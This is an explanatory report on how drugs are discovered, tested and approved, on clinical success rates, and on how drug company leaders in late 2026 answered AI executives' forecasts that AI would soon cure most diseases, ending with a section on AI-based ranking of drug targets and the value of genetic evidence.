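# What drug company leaders said in November 2026 about AI and curing disease

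## How a medicine is found, tested and approved

Pascal Soriot, chief executive of the drug company AstraZeneca, said that disease and biology are complicated and that talk of artificial intelligence curing cancer may be a little premature. The *Wall Street Journal* published his remarks in early November 2026, and the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 relayed them in *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026). His remarks are part of a dispute over forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* quotes one such forecast, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Drug company leaders answer that AI helps them but cannot do this alone, because science knows too little about the human body and testing in people takes too long.

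Much of the disagreement is about which stages of drug development AI can shorten or improve, and how much of the time and failure occurs in those stages.

### From a target to a drug candidate

Most medicines act on a particular molecule in the body, called the drug's target, which is usually a protein. Statins, for instance, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. A company starts with a disease and an idea about which molecule drives it. That idea may rest on little more than a pattern in laboratory data, or the company may have a validated target, meaning that evidence from genetics or an existing drug already shows that acting on the target changes the disease in people.

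The discovery stage runs from the choice of a target to the naming of a drug candidate. Biologists build a test that shows when something acts on the target, and chemists use it to test compounds, which are chemicals that might have an effect. Most compounds never become drugs. Even those that work in the test tend to be too weak, break down too fast in the liver, or act on other proteins as well. Chemists therefore make variants, often hundreds, and test them until they find one that looks good enough to develop towards human trials, which becomes the drug candidate. A drug candidate can also be a biological molecule such as an antibody, which researchers search for in a different way.

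The next step is preclinical testing, the laboratory and animal work that a company does before it gives the drug to people. It produces evidence that a first human dose is reasonably safe and has some prospect of benefit. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* lists the usual materials: cell lines, organoids (miniature tissues grown from cells), chips that imitate an organ, and animals. Researchers generally look first for signs of benefit in animals with something like the disease, then check safety in several species, according to *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review of a psychiatric drug. The company then applies for patents in its main markets, because the human trials will cost far more than the work so far.

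Few compounds become approved medicines, and the reported failure rate depends on when the counting starts. A company that screens a million compounds to find one candidate could truthfully report a failure rate of 99.9999 percent, but the rate would be far lower if it counted only the candidates it tested in animals.

The time these two laboratory stages take can only be estimated roughly, by subtraction. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review that argues for testing methods without animals, puts the whole path at more than 13 years on average. The stages involving people have lately taken about ten, which leaves a little over three years for discovery and preclinical testing together, and perhaps five for slower drugs.

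### Trials in people, and approval

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose. A small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug in doses that researchers raise step by step. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers, so patients take them in phase 1 instead. If phase 1 goes well, the company learns what dose people can tolerate and how long the drug stays in the body.

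In phase 2, researchers give the drug to patients with the disease, still in fairly small trials, to look for early signs of benefit and settle the dose. Phase 3 trials measure benefit in large groups, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They can involve thousands of patients in hospitals on several continents.

Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome its designers choose in advance to decide whether the drug works. In a cancer trial, that might be survival. Survival takes a long time to measure, so many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, which is one reason some drugs pass phase 2 and then fail phase 3.

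After phase 3, the company files its results with a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers judge whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China.

The best recent figures on how often drug candidates fail come from Citeline, a database of drug pipelines. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of candidates that passed each step between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying these shares gives the other columns.

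| Step | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 entering phase 1 | Chance of approval on entering the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 | 14% |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 | 51% |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 | 92% |

Phase 2 has by far the lowest success rate, so improving it would help the most. If every candidate passed phase 1 and the other rates stayed the same, the chance of approval for a drug entering human trials would rise from 6.7 to 14 percent. A perfect success rate in phase 3 instead would raise it to 12 percent, and in phase 2 to 24 percent. Phase 2 also tends to expose wrong ideas about the target, because it is usually the first time that a sizable number of patients with the disease take the drug.

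The failures in these counts include drugs that did not work and candidates that companies dropped because they had fallen behind a rival's or no longer looked profitable. Filipova and colleagues, who gathered published studies covering the years since 1963, attribute 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did too little, harmed people, or was badly absorbed or cleared by the body. Some of these researchers work for groups that oppose animal experiments, and one works for a maker of organ chips, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly. However, they class every undisclosed reason as non-biological, which tends to lower the share of failures attributed to biology.

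Pass rates have also been falling. More than 75 percent of candidates got through phase 1 in 2006–08, and fewer than 40 percent do now. Norstella attributes part of the drop to biomarkers, measurable features of a patient or tumour that help predict disease or response to a drug. Companies increasingly use them to see early whether a drug is having its effect, and save money by stopping sooner when it is not. That alone should have raised the pass rates in phases 2 and 3, but those rates fell as well. Norstella also points to harder diseases with less familiar targets, and to crowded markets in which a drug that is neither first nor best may not be profitable.

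Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the median returned to its 2022 peak in 2025 after falling for two years. A good part of that time is not spent treating patients. Enrolment alone took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Phase 1 is generally the shortest of the three phases and phase 3 the longest, and the regulator's review adds about a year.

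According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over roughly six decades. Filipova and colleagues cite a cost of up to 6 billion dollars for each successful drug, with roughly three quarters of research spending going to candidates that fail. A tool that made every stage faster but didn't lower the failure rate would therefore leave most of the cost problem in place.

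### Why the published figures disagree

Press estimates of how long it takes to develop a medicine vary. Leiden (2026), executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals and one of the sharpest critics of the AI forecasts, gives 10 to 15 years in *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%*. Shrivastav gives 10 to 12 years. *MIT Technology Review* gives seven years, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

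The estimates differ mainly because they start at different points. Leiden's figure runs from the laboratory to approval, while the *MIT Technology Review* figure covers only human testing. IQVIA's ten years also start with the first human dose but include the gaps between trials, which probably explains most of the difference between seven and ten years. The 12-year figure is harder to explain. If the human part now takes ten years, 12 years from the laboratory leaves only two for finding the molecule and testing it in animals, which is quick. The time also depends on the disease. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of 10.8 years for the three phases alone.

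Success rates also vary with the phase at which counting starts. Leiden's article gives two rates that, strictly, do not overlap: the text puts failure in human trials above 90 percent, while the headline gives the industry a success rate of 10 to 20 percent. On the Citeline figures, counting from phase 2 instead of phase 1 gives a success rate of 14 percent, with no change in how any drug performed.

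The success rate also depends on the period measured. The familiar 10 percent figure comes from a 2014 article that put the rate at 10.4 percent (Citeline, 2024), and each later analysis has found a lower rate. Filipova and colleagues found failure rates between about 80 and 91 percent since the 1960s, so "10 to 20 percent" is fair for the past six decades but high for the last ten years. The rate also varies by disease. MedPath's *Biopharma clinical success rates drop to 6.7% amid evolving R&D landscape* reports 19.1 percent for blood disorders, 4.7 percent for cancer and 4.5 percent for respiratory disease, so a company that works mostly on blood disorders will look much more successful than one that works mostly on cancer.

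The 6.7 percent doesn't describe any actual group of drugs, because multiplying the pass rates in the table above mixes different generations of drugs. Many candidates that finished phase 3 between 2014 and 2023 had entered phase 1 before 2014. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, count bias in this method among the faults of earlier work. They instead compared the number of drugs entering phase 1 with the number that won FDA approval, at leading companies from 2006 to 2022. This avoids the multiplication, but approvals lag entries by about a decade, so a company that has recently added many candidates looks worse than it is.

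From here on, "success rate" means the share of drug candidates entering human trials that regulators eventually approve, unless the text names another starting or end point. Across the industry, that rate is currently about 7 percent, or one candidate in fifteen.

### One invented candidate

In a hypothetical example, a company is working on a chronic lung disease. Its biologists suspect that an enzyme that is overactive in patients' lungs contributes to the disease, so they choose it as the target. The chemists screen 200,000 compounds, find 300 that block the enzyme at least weakly, and make 1,500 variants of the most promising. After three years they name one as the drug candidate. Preclinical testing in cells, rats and dogs takes another eighteen months.

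Four and a half years in, the first volunteer swallows a dose. The drug candidate then has about a 1 in 15 chance of approval based on the industry average, or closer to 1 in 22 based on the average for respiratory drugs.

Phase 1 takes a year and sixty volunteers. The company then spends six months planning the next trial. Phase 2 takes two and a half years with 240 patients, and its endpoint is a surrogate, the volume of air a patient can breathe out. Patients on the drug do better than those on placebo. The chance of approval is now about 50 percent, up from 14 percent when the trial began. Nine months later, phase 3 begins. It follows 1,800 patients over four years, with hospital admissions and deaths as its endpoint, and the drug passes again. The company spends three months on its application, and the regulator spends a year reviewing it.

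The drug reaches patients fourteen and a half years after the biologists chose the enzyme and ten years after the first human dose. The trials themselves took seven and a half years. All three numbers are correct, and people quote figures similar to each. If AI had cut the discovery stage from three years to a few weeks, the drug would still have taken about eleven and a half years to reach patients. If the enzyme had turned out not to matter to the disease, the company would most likely have found out in phase 2, about eight years after it started.

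### What "AI" covers here

AI covers several kinds of software. Some models predict the structure of molecules. The best known, AlphaFold, from Google's AI division, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. A chemist who knows the shape of a target can look for compounds that fit it. Other models propose new molecules, including Pfizer's FLOWR, according to Newsroom America. Others analyse patient records, scans and tissue images, for example to find suitable people for a trial. AstraZeneca's project with the software company Oracle, described in pharmaphorum's *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026), applies AI to this kind of patient data. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, now work as research agents that search databases, plan experiments and analyse the results. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude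 had helped a team work out the structure of a vault, a large hollow particle found in cells, which the team had built in bacteria. Claude also helped cut one purification step from about three days to 90 minutes, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026).

An "AI-discovered drug" is one whose target or molecule researchers found largely with AI. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) found that the largest share of AI-assisted drug programmes in small companies used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and only a handful used it for both.

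## What the drug company leaders said, and what they were answering

### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has forecast very fast medical progress from AI since at least October 2024. In an essay that month, which Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes, he predicted that AI would squeeze 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that this timeline depended on "powerful AI" arriving first, and that Amodei described different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness.

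By August 2026 Amodei was writing that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). In a post that month, quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*, he called "AI will cure cancer" a cliche that most people think is deceptive. He added that AI companies "haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

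On 23 September, Amodei made the remark that drug company leaders later attacked, while sharing the news that Anthropic's model Claude had helped find a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), reported his full forecast that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years sounds hard to achieve but could happen if researchers apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. Headlines, including the one on Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026), left out the condition. That condition is demanding because drug companies, hospitals and regulators control most of those stages and Anthropic controls very few.

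Shrivastav reports two forecasts by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division and founded the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Hassabis said AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks. He also predicted an "end of disease", with cures for all illnesses within the next decade, which goes further than Amodei's "most". Faster discovery would save less time than the first forecast suggests, because a decade is closer to the length of the whole path to approval, most of which is human trials.

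Other technology leaders have been vaguer. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with enough computing power, according to Transformer. Elon Musk has predicted that everyone could eventually get the medical care a US president gets, which is about access to treatment and doesn't require new cures.

### The *Wall Street Journal* report

The *Wall Street Journal* had published its report on the drug industry's response by 5 November, when Chinese financial sites were summarising it. The report included three executives.

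Soriot of AstraZeneca made the mildest comment. He said that talk of curing cancer may be a little premature, but he didn't say that AI would never cure it. His comment concerned one group of diseases and was mainly about timing.

Jeff Leiden of Vertex was the harshest, calling the forecasts "complete BS", in Shrivastav's English wording. His main evidence was a trial of about 50 AI firms on Vertex's own compounds, which produced no usable drug. He concluded that AI doesn't work on its own, and that companies claiming otherwise were not telling the truth, at least in Vertex's experience of looking at most of them. The Chinese site 东方财富网 also reports that he rejected the idea that AI will cure 90 percent of human diseases. That figure doesn't appear in the reports of Amodei's September remark. "Most" could mean 51 percent, so Leiden may have been attacking a somewhat stronger claim than Amodei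 made.

George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said that AI will not miraculously turn up and tell researchers what to do, and that it will not shorten 15 years to 5. His statement leaves room for smaller savings, such as a cut from 15 years to 10.

Later coverage has confused what these three were answering. Leiden can't have been replying to Amodei's "relics of the past" quotation, because it comes from a video that Anthropic released on 10 November, at least five days after the Journal's report. Shrivastav's article, updated on 11 November, opens with that quotation and then has Leiden dismissing "these projections", so a reader would assume that he had heard it. According to 金融界, Leiden was dismissing the September remark, but an AI system wrote that article from third-party data, so it is not a strong source on its own.

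### The share-sale video and the replies to it

Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November, ahead of its stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the video Anthropic released for investors. In it, Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He also says that humanity could enter an age of miracles "if we do this right", and that a company that handles the risks well will earn society's trust to operate.

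This forecast was stronger than September's. Amodei had said then that cures were possible, provided AI was used at every stage. He now said that four named diseases "will be" gone, qualified only by "I think", and he changed the deadline from 5–10 years to less than 10.

The letter to investors from Anthropic's seven co-founders, first published with the company's original filing to go public, is more careful. The founders wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. That sentence gives no deadline and leaves out mental illness. Elsewhere they wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach". That would be true if researchers knew how to cure a disease but were still testing the treatment, but the disease couldn't be a relic of the past until patients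 had received it.

Dave Ricks, chairman and chief executive of Eli Lilly, did answer the video. On 11 November the journalist Meg Tirrell posted the "relics" quotation on X and asked what people in biology thought of it. Marcus (2026) reproduces Ricks's reply in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Ricks wrote that it would be amazing but was not likely, because the "map of biology is still largely a blank page" and because proof from randomised trials in people is "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He said he was excited about AI in his industry but expected progress to be "steady and incremental".

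Ricks was already sceptical in March, when he said that language models were not very good at biology or chemistry, according to Fortune's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026). He was criticising one kind of AI, so his comment doesn't conflict with the large sums Lilly has committed to more specialised systems.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, went much further than Ricks. He compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work, and collected posts by others who made the same comparison. The comparison is poor because Holmes made false claims about a product that patients were already using, while Amodei made a forecast, which can be badly wrong or even reckless without being a lie about something that exists.

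On 22 November Leiden published his own article in *Fortune*, arguing that drugs fail mostly because companies choose the wrong target. A day later the *Financial Times* published an interview with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board. *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that he thinks AI probably won't cure cancer within five to ten years, because technology companies underestimate both how complicated drug development is and how little science knows about the body. He estimated that science understands about 5 percent of what happens there. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, he thinks these companies get it wrong because they are used to treating things as engineering problems, while the body is far more complex than code or language.

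Bill Anderson, chief executive of Bayer, spoke at a Reuters conference in New York on 2 December. In Reuters' *Bayer CEO Anderson says AI will not revolutionise medicine overnight* (2026), he calls the notion that AI will cure human disease a "gross oversimplification" and says AI will not revolutionise medicine overnight. That is true, but the forecasters had said five to ten years, not overnight.

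The last of the group to speak was Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, in *MIT Technology Review* on 4 December. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said Pfizer already uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Boshoff said AI was helping with this, but that it "isn’t solved in a day by AI".

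### Three different claims

People in this dispute often seem to contradict each other when they are talking about different things. At least three claims are involved:

- AI speeds up the discovery of drugs.
- AI raises the success rate of the drugs that companies test.
- AI will cure most diseases within a decade.

The table gives each person's position, with a dash where his reported remarks don't address the claim.

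| Speaker | Speeds up discovery | Raises success rates | Cures most diseases within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes; in September, only if AI is used at every stage |
| Hassabis, Google | Yes, from a decade to weeks | – | Yes, all diseases |
| Soriot, AstraZeneca | Yes | Yes, in phase 3 | Premature to say so of cancer |
| Leiden, Vertex | Not on its own | – | "Complete BS" |
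| Yancopoulos, Regeneron | – | – | AI won't cut 15 years to 5 |
| Ricks, Eli Lilly | Expects steady progress in general | – | Not likely |
| Narasimhan, Novartis | Yes, by up to two years | Hopes so | Unlikely for cancer |
| Anderson, Bayer | Not overnight | – | "Gross oversimplification" |
| Boshoff, Pfizer | Helps gradually across the company | An aim, with AI helping | Not "in a day" |

There is little disagreement that AI can speed up drug discovery. Narasimhan thinks it can cut up to two years from the roughly four that Novartis spends on a drug before human trials. Reuters reports that large drug companies use AI to design molecules, pick out the most promising and spot safety risks, and that some have halved their timelines for certain work. Leiden comes closest to disagreeing, but his complaint was that AI firms working alone had not produced a drug, which could be true even if AI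 saves skilled chemists time.

The executives mostly describe hopes about success rates. Novartis wants 12 percent of its drugs to succeed, up from an industry average of 8 percent, and Pfizer wants to double its late-stage successes. Pfizer's goal is ambiguous, since a company can double its successes by running twice as many trials. If Novartis met its goal, the same number of candidates entering human trials would yield 50 percent more medicines. Narasimhan has argued that modest-looking gains would be huge across the industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. By his figures, the big companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years, or about seven or eight a year.

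Only the AI leaders accept the claim about curing most diseases within a decade, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Clinical development currently takes a median of ten years, so a drug approved in late 2036 would typically have had its first human dose at about the time these people were speaking. Even if human testing takes seven years, the figure *MIT Technology Review* gives, the first dose would have to come by the end of 2029. So for Amodei to be right, either most of the necessary cures must be in trials already or very soon, or trials must become much faster. Faster discovery helps get cures into trials sooner but does not speed up the trials themselves. As far as I can see, the argument depends mainly on this, and neither the September post nor the video gives a reason to expect trials to speed up that much.

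The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of diseases or the number of people they affect. There are thousands of rare diseases, many of them genetic, so curing most diseases by number would mean curing a great many that each affect few people. The four in the video kill or disable far more people, though cancer alone is many diseases with different causes. A forecast could be right by one measure and badly wrong by the other. "Cure" is vague too. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, replied to the video that he thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition that people live with, as many do with HIV. That would be a wonderful result, but it would not make cancer a relic of the past.

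### Soriot during 2026

Soriot's November remark sounds less enthusiastic than his remarks earlier in the year. On an earnings call in May, he told investors that AstraZeneca was already using AI throughout the company. "This is not a future ambition," he said, and AI was having a "real, measurable impact today". Potter (2026) reports those remarks, and more detailed ones from around the start of June, in *AstraZeneca CEO*.

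He said that AI can help a company come up with new targets, and can help chemists improve a compound and remove features that they expect to cause side effects. AstraZeneca also wants to halve the time it spends on chemistry, manufacturing and controls, which is the work of finding out how to make a drug reliably and check its quality. With Tempus, which collects data on cancer patients, the company is using AI models to analyse such data to improve drug discovery and the odds of success in late-stage trials. Soriot's reported remarks from the summer don't mention finding suitable patients.

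Soriot's boldest statement was about an AI agent AstraZeneca has built, which combines clinical and laboratory data to predict how likely a phase 3 trial is to succeed. He said the company spends $300 million to $500 million on such a trial, so improving the odds would raise productivity enormously.

At the Citeline pass rates, of 1,000 candidates entering phase 1, 132 reach phase 3, where about 72 pass and 60 fail. Suppose the agent could spot half of the failures in advance and never rejected a drug that would pass. The company would then start 102 phase 3 trials instead of 132, and its phase 3 success rate would rise from 55 to 71 percent. At $400 million a trial, it would save about $12 billion. But the same 72 drugs would pass, so the success rate counted from phase 1 would not change, and patients would get no additional medicines, at least until the company spent the savings on something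 else.

A real agent would also mistakenly stop some drugs that would have worked. It could help patients more directly if its predictions led the company to redesign a trial, for instance with a better dose. Soriot didn't distinguish between stopping drugs and redesigning trials in his remarks, and "increase the probability of success" could describe either.

He probably didn't change his mind between June and November, because it is consistent to think that AI saves a drug company a lot of money and that it won't cure cancer soon. In June he said that the value of AI in the drug industry "is productivity improvement", meaning that companies can design a medicine faster and smarter. He didn't promise in any of the summer remarks to cure cancer or anything else by a particular date. He dwelt on the benefits because he was talking to investors who worried about whether spending on AI would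 pay off, and he had a target of $80 billion in revenue by 2030 to defend. In November he was discussing a forecast that hardly anyone in his industry believes.

Luke Miels, the chief executive of GSK, described a similar division in April. GSK buys ordinary AI tools for cutting costs and puts its best AI people on research, especially the earliest stage. He also wants AI to help GSK find overlooked uses for medicines, including those owned by companies it might buy.

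### Who gains from which answer

Everyone quoted so far has money at stake, and the interests on the two sides are not simply opposed.

Anthropic's interests are the easiest to see. It made the video to sell shares in what Newsroom America's summary calls the largest stock offering in history, and investors would pay more for a company that might cure cancer than for one that sells a good coding assistant. Amodei had been saying much the same for two years, so the timing doesn't show that he was insincere, but it may help explain why he left out the condition he had stated in September.

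Anthropic is also building a drug business. It bought Coefficient Bio, an AI-driven biotech start-up, for $400 million, according to the newsletter Fitt Insider (2026). It then bought a biotech company that has one employee and runs almost entirely on AI. It has a new laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and has hired John Jumper, who co-developed AlphaFold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has started drug discovery programmes for diseases that large drug companies consider unprofitable. This limits direct competition with those companies for now. OpenAI announced in October that it was buying an AI drug discovery company, and Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November.

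The drug companies are customers of the businesses whose forecasts they dismiss. The table lists some of the arrangements, as reported mostly by Fitt Insider, 金融界 and Fortune's *Why big pharma is teaming up with AI giants* (2025).

| Drug company | AI partner | Reported size or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Nvidia | Up to $1 billion over five years, for drug discovery and robotics |
| Eli Lilly | Insilico Medicine | $2.75 billion deal |
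| Merck | Google Cloud | $1 billion deal |
| AstraZeneca | Tempus | $200 million for cancer data and model building |
| Novo Nordisk | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI | Separate partnerships |
| Bristol Myers Squibb and Sanofi | OpenAI or Anthropic | Partnerships |
| Johnson & Johnson | Nvidia | Partnership |
| Bayer | Cradle and Iambic Therapeutics | Antibodies and small molecules |

An executive who has signed deals like these needs shareholders to believe that AI is useful, but also that AI companies can't replace his own, because a drug company would be worth much less if a software firm could produce medicines without it. The view that AI helps but can't do the job alone meets both needs. That doesn't make the view wrong, but seven drug company leaders agreeing on it is weaker evidence than it looks, so the case for it depends on the reasons they give.

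Their claims about data deserve the same caution. Some drug companies told Reuters that decades of drug development data are their biggest advantage over Anthropic. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* takes a similar view, and expects partnerships because it considers Anthropic unlikely to become a drugmaker. The data are surely valuable, but by Leiden's account, giving AI firms access to Vertex's data on 10,000 compounds produced nothing usable.

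Narasimhan's position is the most unusual. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026 and seven months later publicly disagreed with its chief executive, while investors were still weighing the company's claims. Directors have reasons to avoid doing that, so his scepticism deserves slightly more weight than a rival's would, but only slightly, because he also runs a drug company and shares the other leaders' interests.

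People outside the industry share these doubts, which is better evidence that self-interest isn't the only reason for them. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies medical uses of AI, both called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Topol describes himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health. In The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, he calls himself a Hassabis superfan and is delighted that Hassabis endorsed his book.

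## Choosing the target a drug should act on

A drug can do exactly what its chemists designed it to do and still not help patients. Suppose inflamed lungs contain large amounts of a certain protein, and a company makes a drug that blocks it completely. Patients should get better if the protein causes the inflammation, but the drug will probably achieve nothing if the inflammation causes the lungs to make the protein. A tissue sample looks the same in both cases, so the company may not find out which is true until phase 2 trials.

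Vertex's chief scientific officer, David Altshuler, thinks most drugs fail because companies choose the wrong target. He told the trade publication PharmaVoice that the main cause is a "target hypothesis" that is "irrelevant to the patient", rather than bad molecules, the wrong patients or a tough regulator. If he is right, making molecules faster would mostly produce the same failures sooner, and AI could do more good by helping companies choose targets.

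### How AI ranks targets

Humans have about 19,000 genes that encode proteins, and any of those proteins could in principle be a target. A ranking model uses several kinds of data to score the genes for one disease.

The first is human genetics. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of many thousands of people with and without a disease to find small differences that are more common in patients. Such a difference often lies near several genes, and the study doesn't show which of them affects the disease, so a machine-learning model scores each one. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) used scores from a model trained on genes already accepted as causes of disease. A gene's score depends on how far it is from the DNA difference, whether the difference changes how active the gene is, and whether the DNA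 folds in a way that brings the two together. The paper accepted a gene only if it had at least half of the total score of the nearby genes. For example, if three genes score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is accepted because it has two-thirds of the total.

Biologists also measure which genes are unusually active or quiet in diseased tissue, and those genes move up the list. The model may use a map of which proteins bind to or act on each other, and give extra points to a protein whose neighbours already seem linked to the disease. Finally, a language model can search published papers for claims that link a gene to the disease.

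The software combines all this into one score per gene and ranks the genes. Biologists then take perhaps the top twenty, drop those that a drug could not reach or that the heart needs to keep beating, and test the rest. In the lung example, they might switch off each gene in human lung cells and see whether the cells become less inflamed. Most genes will fail this test, and those that pass are still supported only by laboratory evidence.

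AstraZeneca's deal with Tempus shows the kind of data a drug company wants to use. The two companies have worked together since 2021. According to Potter, Tempus will now contribute a large library of cancer patients' records, with identifying details removed, to help build a model. Such a model could find, for instance, that patients whose tumours have a certain overactive gene die sooner, and move that gene up the list.

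### Where the rankings go wrong

That gene might still have nothing to do with why the patients die. Fast-growing tumours switch on many genes, and only some of those genes make them grow. Patient records show which things occur together, and ten times as many records would make the model's estimate of the correlation more precise but add little evidence about the cause.

Inherited DNA is better evidence because people have it from conception, so the disease can't have caused it. The best-known success is PCSK9. People born with a disabled version of this gene have low cholesterol and less heart disease, which suggested that a drug blocking the gene's protein would help, and it did. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of these genetic methods, calls PCSK9 an outlier, so it isn't a fair guide to how well genetic evidence usually works.

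*Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reports that targets were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval if their genes had disease-linked DNA changes that probably damage the protein itself. They were 1.57 times as likely if the only evidence was that the same stretch of DNA affected both the disease and a molecular measurement such as gene activity. The weaker evidence still helps, but a model that treats the two kinds as equal will rank some genes too high.

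Rankings also tend to favour well-studied genes. If 4,000 papers mention one gene and 12 mention another, the first will have more reported links to the disease and more known neighbours on the protein map, even if the two matter equally, because biologists have studied it more. A model trained on accepted disease genes may also have learned to recognise well-studied genes. One check is to train the model only on papers published before a cutoff, for example 2015, and see whether it picks out targets that succeeded later. Without a test like this, many familiar names near the top of a list could mean either that the model works or that it favours genes with more papers.

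A ranking can also identify the right gene without showing whether a drug should increase or decrease the activity of its protein. Some diseases occur because a protein is too active or not active enough, so a drug that changes its activity in the wrong direction could make patients worse. Most of the genetic data that Minikel and colleagues used do not record the direction.

### What genetic support is worth

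Minikel and colleagues measured how much genetic evidence improves a drug's chances of success. They took 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease from Citeline's database, covering single-drug projects added since 2000, and compared them with 81,939 links between genes and diseases or other traits. A pairing had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Of the pairings, 7.3 percent had this support.

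They then divided the share of supported pairings that got from phase 1 to the market by the same share for unsupported ones. The result was 2.6. If 10 percent of unsupported pairings succeeded, for example, 26 percent of supported ones would.

The advantage was larger, at 3.7, for genes that cause Mendelian diseases, which are inherited and result from a fault in a single gene. It also grew with the model's estimated probability that the gene was the right one. It exceeded 3 in blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. In most disease areas it was greatest in phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase 1, as expected if genetics identifies targets that drive the disease.

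The size of the genetic effect made no clear difference. Common variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block have only small effects, yet statins work well, because a drug can change a protein much more than a common variant does. Ranking targets by the size of their genetic effect would therefore miss good ones.

The industry's 6.7 percent success rate already includes some drugs with genetic support, so multiplying it by 2.6 would overstate the success rate of supported drugs. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8 percent of pairings now in trials. If the same share applies to Citeline's candidates, the success rate is about 6 percent without genetic support and 16 percent with it, so about five out of six supported candidates would still fail. For single-gene diseases, the success rate would be about 23 percent. These estimates are rough because a pairing can succeed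 through any of several drugs, and so succeeds more often than a single candidate. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* applies the same method to 37,377 pairings outside cancer, of which 12 percent had reached approval.

Most of the genetic evidence in these studies appeared after the companies had started their projects. According to the review that calls PCSK9 an outlier, the studies therefore don't show how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets in advance. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested this directly and found that genetic evidence predicted later success for Mendelian diseases, where the causal gene is clear. The question is more open for common diseases.

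*Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that the odds of having genetic support were 27 percent lower for trials that stopped early. Genetic support was also less common in withdrawn trials, which end before enrolling any patients. The drug can't have failed in those trials, so the link between genetic support and completing a trial may partly reflect companies putting more money and patience into projects with stronger science behind them.

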